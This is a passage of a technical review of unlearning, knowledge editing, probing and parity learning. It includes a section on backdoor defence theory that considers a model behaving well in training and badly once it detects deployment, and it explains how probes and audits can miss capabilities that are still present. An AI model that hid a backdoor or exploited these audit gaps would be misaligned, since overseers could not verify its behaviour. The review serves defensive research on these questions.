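Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They let the digits 0 to 4 update only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16, and added a penalty for using more numbers than necessary. A separate decoder given only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Without routing, an autoencoder trained on only one set of digits can also reconstruct the other well, because the two sets share features.

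One unlearning method adds extra neurons to a language model, routes the unwanted material to them during training, and deletes them afterwards. It was tested on a small model trained on children's stories, where the aim was to remove stories about forests and trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, the method outperformed every alternative tested, including filtering out the labelled stories and training from scratch.

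Filtering has no effect on unlabelled stories, but routing can affect them through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also came to represent related words, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This is probably because once one part of the network computes a useful feature, the network uses it on unlabelled examples too, which reduces the training pressure to learn the feature elsewhere.

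In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used a variant called selective gradient masking to vary entanglement. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. During masking, biology articles updated only these reserved components. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved components off so that the rest of the model learnt to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model normally.

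The six models used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. Three distance measures confirmed that more masking moved the models' representations of biology further from those of other text, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Wybitul and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods instead of deleting the biology part. These methods used no information about how the models had been trained.

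They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The retain cost is the rise in loss on unrelated text at that point. They also measured the loss on neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, which the unlearning methods did nothing to protect. The table compares the most separated models with the one trained without masking:

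| Unlearning method | Retain cost | Cost to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear pattern |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |

(The first method is gradient ascent that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently. The last one trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values.)

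The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent. For weight divergence regularisation, the margins of error overlap. RMU did so little damage to begin with that reducing it fourfold has little practical value. The model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models.

Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, while this one kept both fixed and varied only the model. But as Wybitul and colleagues note, masking may change more than entanglement. For example, it concentrates biology in a small part of the network, which could itself make unlearning easier. They also trained only one model at each level of masking, and entanglement can vary between random seeds, as it did in the parity networks. The agreement between three methods makes a seed effect less likely, but training more models at each level would show whether there is one.

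### Changing one fact

Knowledge editing replaces a fact instead of removing it. Many editing methods treat an MLP layer as a memory. The pattern of active neurons, k, serves as a key, and the layer's output weights W turn it into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the layer return a new value v for the same key, one can change the weights to

W + (v - Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

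For another key k′, the output then shifts by (v - Wk) times (k·k′)/(k·k). If the two keys have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the output for k′ shifts by 30% as much as the output for k. ROME, a widely used method from 2022, makes a similar change to one layer but adjusts it for the keys that occur in a large body of text, which reduces the interference but doesn't eliminate it.

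Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied the side effects in an artificial world where they knew every fact. This world had 2,048 entities arranged in three circles, each in a random order. Each fact identified the entity one to four places from another in either direction, such as the entity three places clockwise from entity 8 in the second circle. A two-layer transformer learnt these facts from random walks around the circles. It recalled 94–99% of them and correctly combined two facts 79–94% of the time. Its internal representations formed rings that matched the circles.

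Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to correct facts that the model had learnt wrongly. Instead of improving, recall fell by about 22 percentage points on average. Next they replaced correct facts with false ones, moving the answer one to four places around the circle. They also measured the distances between the representations of all pairs of entities, before the edit (D) and after it (D*), and computed the distortion

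R = ‖D* - D‖ / ‖D‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. These are the average results for the facts that the edit was supposed to protect:

| Places moved | Fall in recall (points) | Fall in combining two facts (points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 71.2 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 27.3 |

These facts belong to a different circle from the edited one, so the new fact did not require them to change, and their loss is a side effect of the edit.

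Nishi and colleagues call the distortion of the rings "representation shattering" and propose that it causes the damage. For the corrective edits, R and the fall in accuracy were closely related (r² = 0.905). But R also responds to changes in scale. An edit that moved all representations 2.8 times further apart without changing the shape of the ring would have an R of 1.8, the same as the nearly harmless edits. An R of 20.8 means that the distances overall grew at least 19-fold, so some of the harm might come from the increase in scale. Plots of the representations show that the rings also break up. Nishi and colleagues consider the evidence for a causal link compelling but don't claim to have proved it.

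They found a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B, whose representations of the months form a ring. They made 36 false edits, such as "January is followed eight months later by August", with answers that were one, two or three months too early. Larger shifts distorted the ring more and gradually lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test. The experiment used many related edits that all contradict the calendar, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a single ordinary correction. Most facts also have no obvious distance between the true answer and a false one, as when an edit replaces one head of a company with another.

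AlphaEdit, a newer method, is designed to prevent the damage by allowing only weight changes that leave the outputs for a chosen set of protected keys unchanged. Such a change can use only the part of the new key that is at right angles to every protected key. If that part is a tenth of the key's length, the change has to be ten times as large as an unrestricted one. Nishi and colleagues found that more distant edits caused more distortion with AlphaEdit too.

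*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit on language models that had memorised personal details of invented people. AlphaEdit could not remove some people's details without also losing similar details about others. Stronger settings reduced the models' recall of both almost equally. Similar records probably produce similar keys, which would make them hard for AlphaEdit to separate.

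### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

ROME's designers used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit. Causal tracing first adds noise to the subject's name in a prompt. In one example about the Space Needle, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original hidden states in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns. The layers that bring back the most seem to carry the fact.

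These are not necessarily the best layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. With ROME, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Apart from the last layer, ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible change at every layer they tried, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little, at most 3.2 percentage points, with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so.

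However, they judged their edits by the model's answers, and a model can give the edited answer while still storing the original fact. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing mostly finds components that turn stored knowledge into an answer, so they looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. In three language models with seven to nine billion parameters, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states, and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport.

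These edits also changed the answers to multiple-choice questions, where edits to other components scored more than 40 percentage points lower. To test relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. About 20% of the original knowledge returned, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. Probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after the edits guided by causal tracing. This is good evidence that the choice of layers affects how long an edit lasts, but it comes from a single task, because relearning in the others was too easy or too hard to tell the methods apart.

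Guo and colleagues had to infer where the facts were, whereas in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) controlled the location. They worked with value vectors, each of which contains the weights through which one MLP neuron writes to the residual stream. They first fine-tuned all of a language model's parameters on the questions about invented authors that it should retain. They then taught it the questions it should forget, updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. Finally, they applied four unlearning methods either to those vectors or to a different random 10%.

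The true location gave no better balance between forgetting and retention, and none of the differences was statistically significant in either model. When the MLP layers were trained directly to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never learnt the forget set, the wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones. So a change in one place can compensate for knowledge stored in another. This experiment didn't test whether the knowledge would return with further training.

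*LACUNA* gives a more favourable result for localisation. Boglioni and colleagues continued pretraining models with one and seven billion parameters, confining the information about each of six groups of invented people to its own random 5% of the weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. After unlearning, they used AUROC to measure how well the changes to the weights identified the weights that stored the forget set.

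For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, suppressed the answers very well but scored 0.515, barely above chance. A simple method that could change only the correct weights scored 0.915, as expected. It also made the model forget slightly more than SimNPO did, with less harm to the model's general abilities. With this method, the model leaked the fewest addresses after the researchers fine-tuned it on other people's details and asked for the forgotten ones up to 200 times. But SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driving licences.

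The disagreement with Lee and colleagues may come from how the two studies stored the knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' study, the target vectors had already helped to learn the retain set, so changing them could damage retained facts as easily as changing any other vectors. In *LACUNA*, information about the people to forget and the people to keep was stored in separate weights. If this explanation is right, knowing where knowledge is stored would help only when it is not entangled with what the model should keep. No experiment has tested this directly. The studies also made different comparisons, since Lee and colleagues applied the same method to two regions of equal size, while *LACUNA* mainly compares different methods.

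Later work on ordinary models is also divided. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that, in a model that handles images and text, unlearning people worked best when the updates were made to the MLP layers with the highest causal tracing scores. Updating random layers caused forgetting only when retention collapsed. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but updating them barely reduced the target knowledge, so tracing scores alone would not have shown which layers to update.

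*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that localisation helps with factual knowledge, which depends mostly on MLP layers, but not with skills that depend on attention. This could explain some of the conflict, but not the negative results of Hase and Lee, since both studies edited facts in MLP layers. *CLUE* (2025) finds that methods which first locate the knowledge preserve more of a model's other abilities than general fine-tuning does. But without a comparison to changing the same number of randomly selected parameters, we can't tell whether the benefit comes from changing the right parameters or just fewer of them.

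Better localisation hasn't made unlearning permanent either. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), models that had unlearnt hazardous knowledge by different methods all started with test scores of about 40%. The model whose edits were causally located generally recovered the knowledge more slowly, but all of them recovered it under a strong enough intervention. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the location of knowledge as one piece of evidence about which parameters to update, and lets that choice change during unlearning.

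Boglioni and colleagues conclude that for sensitive data it may be better to confine memorisation to chosen parts of a model during training than to search for it afterwards. Gradient routing does this, and because of absorption it doesn't need complete labels. But developers must know before training what they may want to remove, so routing doesn't help with a capability they discover only later.

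## What can probes and queries reveal about a function hidden in a network?

A developer who tries to remove an unwanted capability from a trained network can check the result in two main ways. They can train a probe on the network's activations, or they can query the model, which means choosing inputs and looking at the answers. Parities show that a simple probe can fail completely on a function that the activations determine exactly, while well-chosen queries can identify a function that would take an impractical number of random examples to learn.

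### Why a linear probe can't read an XOR

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the hidden state consists of just two bits:

| x1 | x2 | XOR, x1x2 | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | b + w1 + w2 |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | b + w1 - w2 |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | b - w1 + w2 |
| -1 | -1 | +1 | b - w1 - w2 |

To read the XOR, the probe needs a positive score in the top and bottom rows and a negative score in the middle two. But the top and bottom scores add up to 2b, and so do the middle two, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible for any choice of weights.

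A linear probe can get three of the four rows right, such as by computing OR, but ordinary training usually doesn't reach even that 75% accuracy. The average hidden state is (0, 0) for both values of the XOR, and *LEACE* proves that when the averages are equal, no linear probe can beat the best constant answer on any convex loss. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, embedded two random bits in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to report whether they were equal. The linear probe was right 50.1% of the time. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply activations, was always right.

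The XOR becomes linearly readable as soon as the network computes one more suitable quantity. If the bits a and b are 0 or 1, then

a XOR b = a + b - 2(a AND b),

so a probe that also has access to the AND can read the XOR.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE makes the average hidden state the same for every value of a label. For the XOR of the two bits above, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would leave the hidden state unchanged. A linear probe would then fail to detect the XOR, which would seem to be gone, although the product of the two activations still gives it on every input. Single features can survive LEACE in a similar way. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups afterward.

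More flexible probes don't solve the whole problem, because someone reading the hidden state may have information that the probe isn't given. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case. Let W and Z be independent fair coin flips, and let the hidden state contain only W XOR Z. The hidden state is then independent of Z, so no probe can predict Z from it better than chance. But anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

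They also prove that linear erasure conflicts with usefulness when W and Z are associated. Their main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays, where W is a collapsed lung and Z is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A score that averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube, therefore averages about 0.88 on images with a tube and 0.11 on the others. LEACE requires these two averages to be equal, so every linear score must either stop distinguishing the diagnoses on average or depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

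After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the edited representations detected tubes less well than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone. An audit that made this comparison would have passed the edit, even though tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovers most of the lost accuracy on the diagnosis but deliberately leaves the overall association between W and Z in place, and its guarantee is still only linear.

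Methods that target nonlinear information also have weaknesses. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that earlier nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether an attribute is gone or only harder to recover. The guarantees for its own method hold under stated conditions on the whole population of inputs. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) finds a trade-off between erasing an attribute and keeping the representation useful, which is milder in more capable models with better separated features. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), which aimed to make features harder to learn, LEACE worked reliably, but all the quadratic methods backfired in some cases.

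### XORs inside language models

Rohin Shah suggested in an online discussion that a language model might have a linear direction for the XOR of two unrelated features, even though it has no obvious use for one. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to prove him wrong.

Marks took statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, could detect which speaker was named and whether the statement contained "not". They could also detect the XOR of these two features with nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. The same was true of other arbitrary pairs, such as whether a text contained "true" and whether it contained "banana".

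In one variation, Marks split the statements into those with and without "not", then subtracted each group's average hidden state from the hidden states in that group. This makes the averages equal, so a linear probe can no longer detect "not". But a linear probe could still read the XOR of "not" and "Alice", so someone who knows who is speaking can recover the erased feature, as in the coin-flip example of He and colleagues.

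The result doesn't hold equally well across models and datasets. One commenter tried a similar experiment on another model and a set of product reviews. The probes were over 90% accurate on the single features but at most 75% accurate on their XOR, which a probe could achieve by computing OR instead. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, other researchers found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

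The size of a network's hidden state also limits how many XORs it can make linearly readable. n features have 2^n possible XORs. In reply to Marks, a commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that a hidden state needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions to make all of them linearly readable. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is too few for all the XORs of 25 features. But the argument doesn't rule out that the model represents the XOR of every pair of those features, since there are only 300 pairs.

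### Where do the XORs come from?

The XOR is probably readable because of something the model learnt in training, not by chance. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the speaker and the word "not", but their accuracy on the XOR of the two was no higher than the 75% that an OR gives.

One commenter, Hoagy, suggested that interference could explain the XOR. If the model computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, and the difference is consistent, a probe can use it to read the XOR. Another idea was that early layers compute many combinations that later layers might use. Shah thought that some XORs are useful and others accidental, and that both kinds would usually be weaker than the features they combine. This fits Marks's observation that the XOR accounted for much less of the variation in the hidden states than those features did.

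Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers a more precise account based on a toy model. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons received 100 inputs, of which only three were on at a time, and had to compute the AND of every pair. After training, each neuron had one of only two weights on each input, typically about 0.1 or -0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are:

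| Inputs | P: both weights 0.1 | Q: 0.1 and -0.25 | R: -0.25 and 0.1 | T: both -0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network was trained to compute the AND, which is 4(P - Q - R + T). But the four columns are linearly independent, so a probe can combine them into any function of the two inputs. For example, the XOR is (20/3)(Q + R - 2T). It became readable as a by-product of the ANDs, with some noise from the other inputs, even though the network never had to compute it.

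Reading the XOR takes larger weights than reading a single input, with the largest weight about 13 for the XOR and 4 for the single input. Since most training methods penalise large weights, training will usually produce a probe that reads the single feature when both fit the data. This explanation is plausible for language models too, but Newgas tested only toy networks whose inputs were already separate.

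### What can a probe certify?

XOR directions can mislead someone who trains a probe on narrow data. Suppose a is the feature of interest, and b is another feature that is always -1 in the training set. The XOR ab then equals -a on every training example, so a probe can use either direction. If both are equally strong, the probe will learn the score a - ab. This score equals 2a on the training data, but it is zero whenever b is +1, so the probe does no better than chance on those inputs.

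If the XOR direction is only half as strong, the score becomes a(1 - b/4). It falls from 1.25a to 0.75a when b changes, so the probe still classifies correctly but tolerates less noise. This may be why probes often work on new kinds of data despite the XORs. In Marks's experiments, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but probes transferred much less well from ordinary to negated statements.

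A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a capability is gone. If the probe is trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, an AUROC of 0.5 is guaranteed and shows nothing about new data. Even on new data, a failed probe is little evidence that the information can't be read from combinations of features or by a reader who knows more. He et al. recommend also testing within each class of the task, with nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, because a network may make an XOR readable without ever using it.

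Some safety-relevant properties are XORs. Lee and Kondor consider a model that should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The model makes a mistake when the request is harmful or it refuses, but not both. A linear combination of a harmfulness score and a refusal score detected these mistakes with an AUROC of 0.906, and a quadratic function of the same two scores reached about 0.975.

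Here the researchers knew which two scores to combine. If they hadn't, a quadratic probe on the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B would have had about 13 million coefficients, and a cubic probe about 22 billion. Lee and Kondor's unrestricted quadratic probes overfitted even on 60 scores. Finding an unknown parity in a network's activations is still parity learning, and it gets harder with each feature added to the parity.

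### Queries make parities easy

Queries can be much more informative than random examples because the auditor can choose inputs that differ in only one bit. Suppose a model computes the parity of an unknown subset of 1,000 bits, but is wrong on 10% of inputs. The auditor can test one bit by running the model on a random input, then again with that bit flipped. If both answers are correct, they differ exactly when the bit is in the subset. Each input is random on its own, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 20%, and a majority vote over 50 such pairs is almost certain to be right.

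Finding the whole subset takes about 100,000 queries, however many bits it contains. By contrast, the fastest algorithm described earlier for learning from random noisy examples takes about n^(0.75k) steps, which is 10^45 for a parity of 20 bits.

The Goldreich-Levin algorithm, published in 1989, also works when the model agrees with a parity only slightly more than half the time. It finds every parity whose correlation with the function exceeds a threshold τ. It decides which bits to include one at a time, and for each partial choice it estimates the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients on all subsets that fit that choice. At each stage it keeps only the partial choices whose sum is above τ², and there can be at most 1/τ² of these, for the same reason as in the SQ bound. The estimates require pairs of inputs that agree on all the undecided bits, which random samples almost never contain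 when hundreds of bits are undecided.

But queries reveal only the function the model computes, so they can't distinguish a network that has lost the neuron for a clause from one that still has the neuron but doesn't use its output.

### Flagging a suspicious input

Queries can also miss unwanted behaviour that appears on very few inputs, such as a backdoor whose trigger is one particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can recognise the trigger as it arrives. They define a game:

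1. An attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

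The defender has a complete description of the function and can generate random examples labelled by it. The attacker must choose f before knowing the trigger. Otherwise, the original and changed functions could play symmetrical roles, and for some very simple classes the defender could do no better than guess.

Parities are trivially safe in this game on uniform inputs, because two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, which rules out a small change. Two different k-juntas disagree on at least a 2^(-2k) fraction of inputs, which is 1 in 64 for k = 3. DNFs offer less protection, because two DNFs that differ by one long clause agree on almost all inputs.

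With unlimited computation, the best possible defence has a failure probability that grows in proportion to ε times the class's VC dimension, until the defence is no better than guessing. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender learns a new function from a sample labelled by the suspect one, and uses it to predict the output on the given input. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. For a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in 100,000, each sample has about 20,000 examples, and the proof shows that the defence fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

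The predictor in this proof takes exponential time, but any efficient learning algorithm for the class can replace it. An efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. Christiano and colleagues also prove that the converse fails, in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. Their example is a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. The class is still efficiently defendable because any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no small change available, as with parities.

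### When defence is easier than learning

Small decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree tests one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly distributed, the defender only has to check how deep the leaf is.

A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 20 about once in a million tries, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves it lands at depth 20 or more at most 0.1% of the time. Suppose the changed tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2^40. The trigger follows one path in the original tree and another in the changed tree. Every input that matches the bits fixed by these two paths gets different answers from the two trees, so the paths must fix at least 40 bits between them. The trigger is random, so its leaf in the original tree is almost certainly at a depth of less than 20. Its leaf in the changed tree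 must then be deeper than 20, and the defender can flag it.

This takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and needs no random examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for learning such trees from uniform random examples, but there is one for learners that can make queries. A defender who has the tree can answer those queries itself, so the slower defence based on learning is also available.

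They call the depth check a mechanistic defence, because it looks at how the function computes its answer. Extending it to Boolean formulas is difficult. They give an example of a formula altered on a single input where looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs would not reveal the change, because every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence against backdoors exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, even if the defender can inspect the whole circuit. Neural networks can compute such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network. But the proof relies on deliberately obfuscated circuits, which they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce. A defender may also have access to the training process,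 which their setup doesn't allow for.

They are motivated by the possibility that a model behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. The comparison is weakest in assuming a random trigger, since the training process would determine which inputs cause such a model to behave badly. They also regard defences based on learning as unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process would have produced the problem. The reservation about random triggers applies to unlearning too, since the prompts that bring back a suppressed skill are not chosen at random.

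### Removing a change without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, let the attacker choose the trigger but assume that the correct labels have a simple structure that the attacker can't influence. Their approach removes backdoors without detecting them first, and they compare it to washing one's hands.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
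|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Random | Attacker chooses it |
| Input distribution and correct function | Attacker chooses them | Outside the attacker's control |
| Function class | Original and changed functions both belong to a known class | Correct labels are close to a simple function; the suspect model can be anything accurate enough |
| Defender's access | Full description of the function | Queries, and in some cases correctly labelled examples |
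| Outcome | A warning about one input | A clean model or a clean answer |

If the function is a parity, the defender can get a clean answer for an input x without querying the model on x. The defender chooses a random input u and multiplies it by x bit by bit to get a third input, xu. The parity of x equals the parity of u times the parity of xu, so the defender only needs to query the model on u and xu. These are each uniformly random, whatever x the attacker has in mind. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, the product is wrong at most 10% of the time, and a majority vote over 15 independent tries is wrong about once in 30,000. The idea dates from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s, and Goldwasser and colleagues develop it for linear and polynomial functions of real numbers.

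Their method for producing a whole clean model applies when the correct labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function, one whose nonzero Fourier coefficients are all fairly large. This class includes juntas and shallow decision trees. The defender uses Goldreich-Levin to find the large coefficients of the suspect model and builds a new model from them. For example, every Fourier coefficient of a three-bit junta is a multiple of 1/4. If the suspect model disagrees with the junta on 5% of inputs, no coefficient changes by more than 0.1. If the estimates are precise enough, rounding each to the nearest multiple of 1/4 recovers the junta, whichever 5% of the answers the attacker changed.

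The method is worthwhile only if it takes less work than learning the function again from clean data. For a long parity with noisy labels, it takes far less work, because the developer can query the suspect model on any input, while a fixed dataset has labels only for the inputs it contains. If the function is easy to learn from examples, the developer might as well train a new model.

The guarantee also depends on knowing what kind of function the correct labels follow, and nobody knows this for the correct answers to ordinary prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every distribution. Because the method preserves whatever the model does on most inputs, it can remove rare deviations but not a skill that the model uses routinely.

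## Do the results hold for transformers, realistic data and pretrained models?

Most of the theorems so far concern shallow networks that start from random weights and learn from independent, uniformly random inputs. A language model is a deep transformer trained on text, and it has already learnt a great deal before anyone edits it. Researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time, and some of the results changed completely.

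### Inputs with structure

Parities are hard to learn from uniform inputs because no single bit correlates with the label. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) make only half of the inputs uniform. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all +1 or all -1, and the rest are random. If k is odd, the label, which is the product of these k bits, then equals each of them. Over the whole dataset, each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, and each irrelevant bit has none.

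They prove that gradient descent can learn parities from this mixture. After the first step, some neurons have large, nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and tiny weights elsewhere. The Fourier gap has the same effect on uniform inputs, but its signal shrinks as the number of input bits n grows, while the signal from this mixture doesn't. Later steps find suitable output weights, and the network then also answers correctly on the uniform half, where no single bit helps predict the parity on its own. A method that only reweights a fixed list of features fails on some of these parities unless the list or the weights grow exponentially with k. However, the theorem lets k grow only about as fast as the tenth root of n, so doubling k requires about a thousand times as many input bits.

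The structured share of the data could be much smaller than half. If the share is s, each relevant bit has a correlation of s with the label, and detecting that correlation takes on the order of 1/s² examples. With a 1% share, about 10,000 examples would reveal the bits of a five-bit parity among 1,000 inputs. With uniform inputs alone, finding those bits from the first gradient would take about 10^12 examples. These figures are calculated from the construction and are not part of the theorem, but they suggest that hardness results for uniform inputs are fragile.

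### Examples that resemble the previous one

Structure can also lie in the order of the examples. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, generate inputs by a random walk that at each step either stays put or flips one random bit. Each input is still uniformly random on its own, but if the label changes between consecutive inputs, the bit that flipped must be relevant. For a four-bit parity among 1,000 bits, it takes about 2,100 flips on average for every relevant bit to flip at least once. The learner gets the same information as an auditor who flips one bit of a query, but without choosing any inputs.

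Cornacchia and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can use this information if the loss compares changes. Their temporal-difference loss is

(α/2)(Δy - Δŷ)² + ((1-α)/2)(y - ŷ)²,

where y is the label, ŷ is the network's output, and Δ is the change since the previous example. With α = 0 this is the ordinary squared error. Training starts with α = 1 and all hidden weights at zero, so at first the network's output doesn't change. The first update to the weight on bit j is then proportional to the sum of Δy · Δxj over the batch. For an irrelevant bit, every term is zero, because the label never changes when that bit flips. For a relevant bit of a parity, each flip adds +4 or -4, depending on the other relevant bits. These terms average zero, but their sum wanders away from zero, so the relevant weights move and the irrelevant ones don't.

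The output weights are then trained with squared error. This can fail if the relevant weights are equal. All the neurons start out the same, so they have the same weights after the first update. If x1 and x2 had equal weights, each neuron would give the same output for (+1, -1) and (-1, +1). Much of the proof shows that such equal weights are unlikely.

For a fixed number of relevant bits, the number of examples needed grows about linearly with the number of inputs. The theorem's other constants are enormous. For example, halving the allowed probability of failure multiplies the required length of the second phase by about 260,000. The theorem therefore describes how training requirements grow but doesn't predict training times.

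Standard losses score each example separately, so averaging over a long stretch of the walk gives almost the same gradient as independent uniform inputs. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that training with squared error or hinge loss therefore gains little from the walk when batches are large. For parities, however, their bound rules out linear-time learning only when there are more than six relevant bits and batches are larger than about n^7, which is 780 billion examples for 50 inputs.

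Their experiments used a batch size of one, which the bound doesn't cover. A four-layer network learnt a five-bit parity among 50 bits from the walk with either loss, and squared error sometimes worked better. From independent examples, the networks learnt nothing significant in the same time. Another experiment used a seven-bit junta, (1/2)x1x2x3x4x5(1 + x6 + x7 - x6x7), as the target. The theory of the leap predicts that the network learns the five-bit term first, but on the walk it learnt the relevant terms at about the same time. The order of learning therefore depends on how the examples arrive as well as on the target.

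### Hard in the worst case, easy in practice?

The statistical query bound guarantees that any given learner fails on some parity, but it doesn't show that typical targets are hard. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that gradient descent can fail on hard targets without getting stuck in a bad local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss.

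Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, in which each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it by a function that is linear in each input separately. Such a network can compute any Boolean formula that uses each variable at most once, including a parity, so some of its possible targets are ones that gradient descent can't learn in polynomial time. Yet they prove that every local minimum is global if the weights are the smallest that give the same function. Gradient flow that starts from weights with this property preserves it. They checked the two main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

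They attribute the hardness to a very flat saddle point. For a parity of all n bits, this is the network in which every entry of every node is 1/2. It gives both answers a score of 1/2 on every input. Close to this point, moving the weights by a distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For 64 bits and r = 0.1, that is a constant times 10^-33, so the gradient gives almost no indication of which direction lowers the loss.

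The result holds when the loss is squared error over the whole input distribution, the network can represent the target, and its connections have no loops. Furman and colleagues show that dropping these conditions can allow bad local minima. They conjecture that other hard targets have similar saddles. So we have a possible explanation for why the worst cases are hard, but no test for whether a particular skill in a language model is one of them.

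### What transformers learn from noisy data

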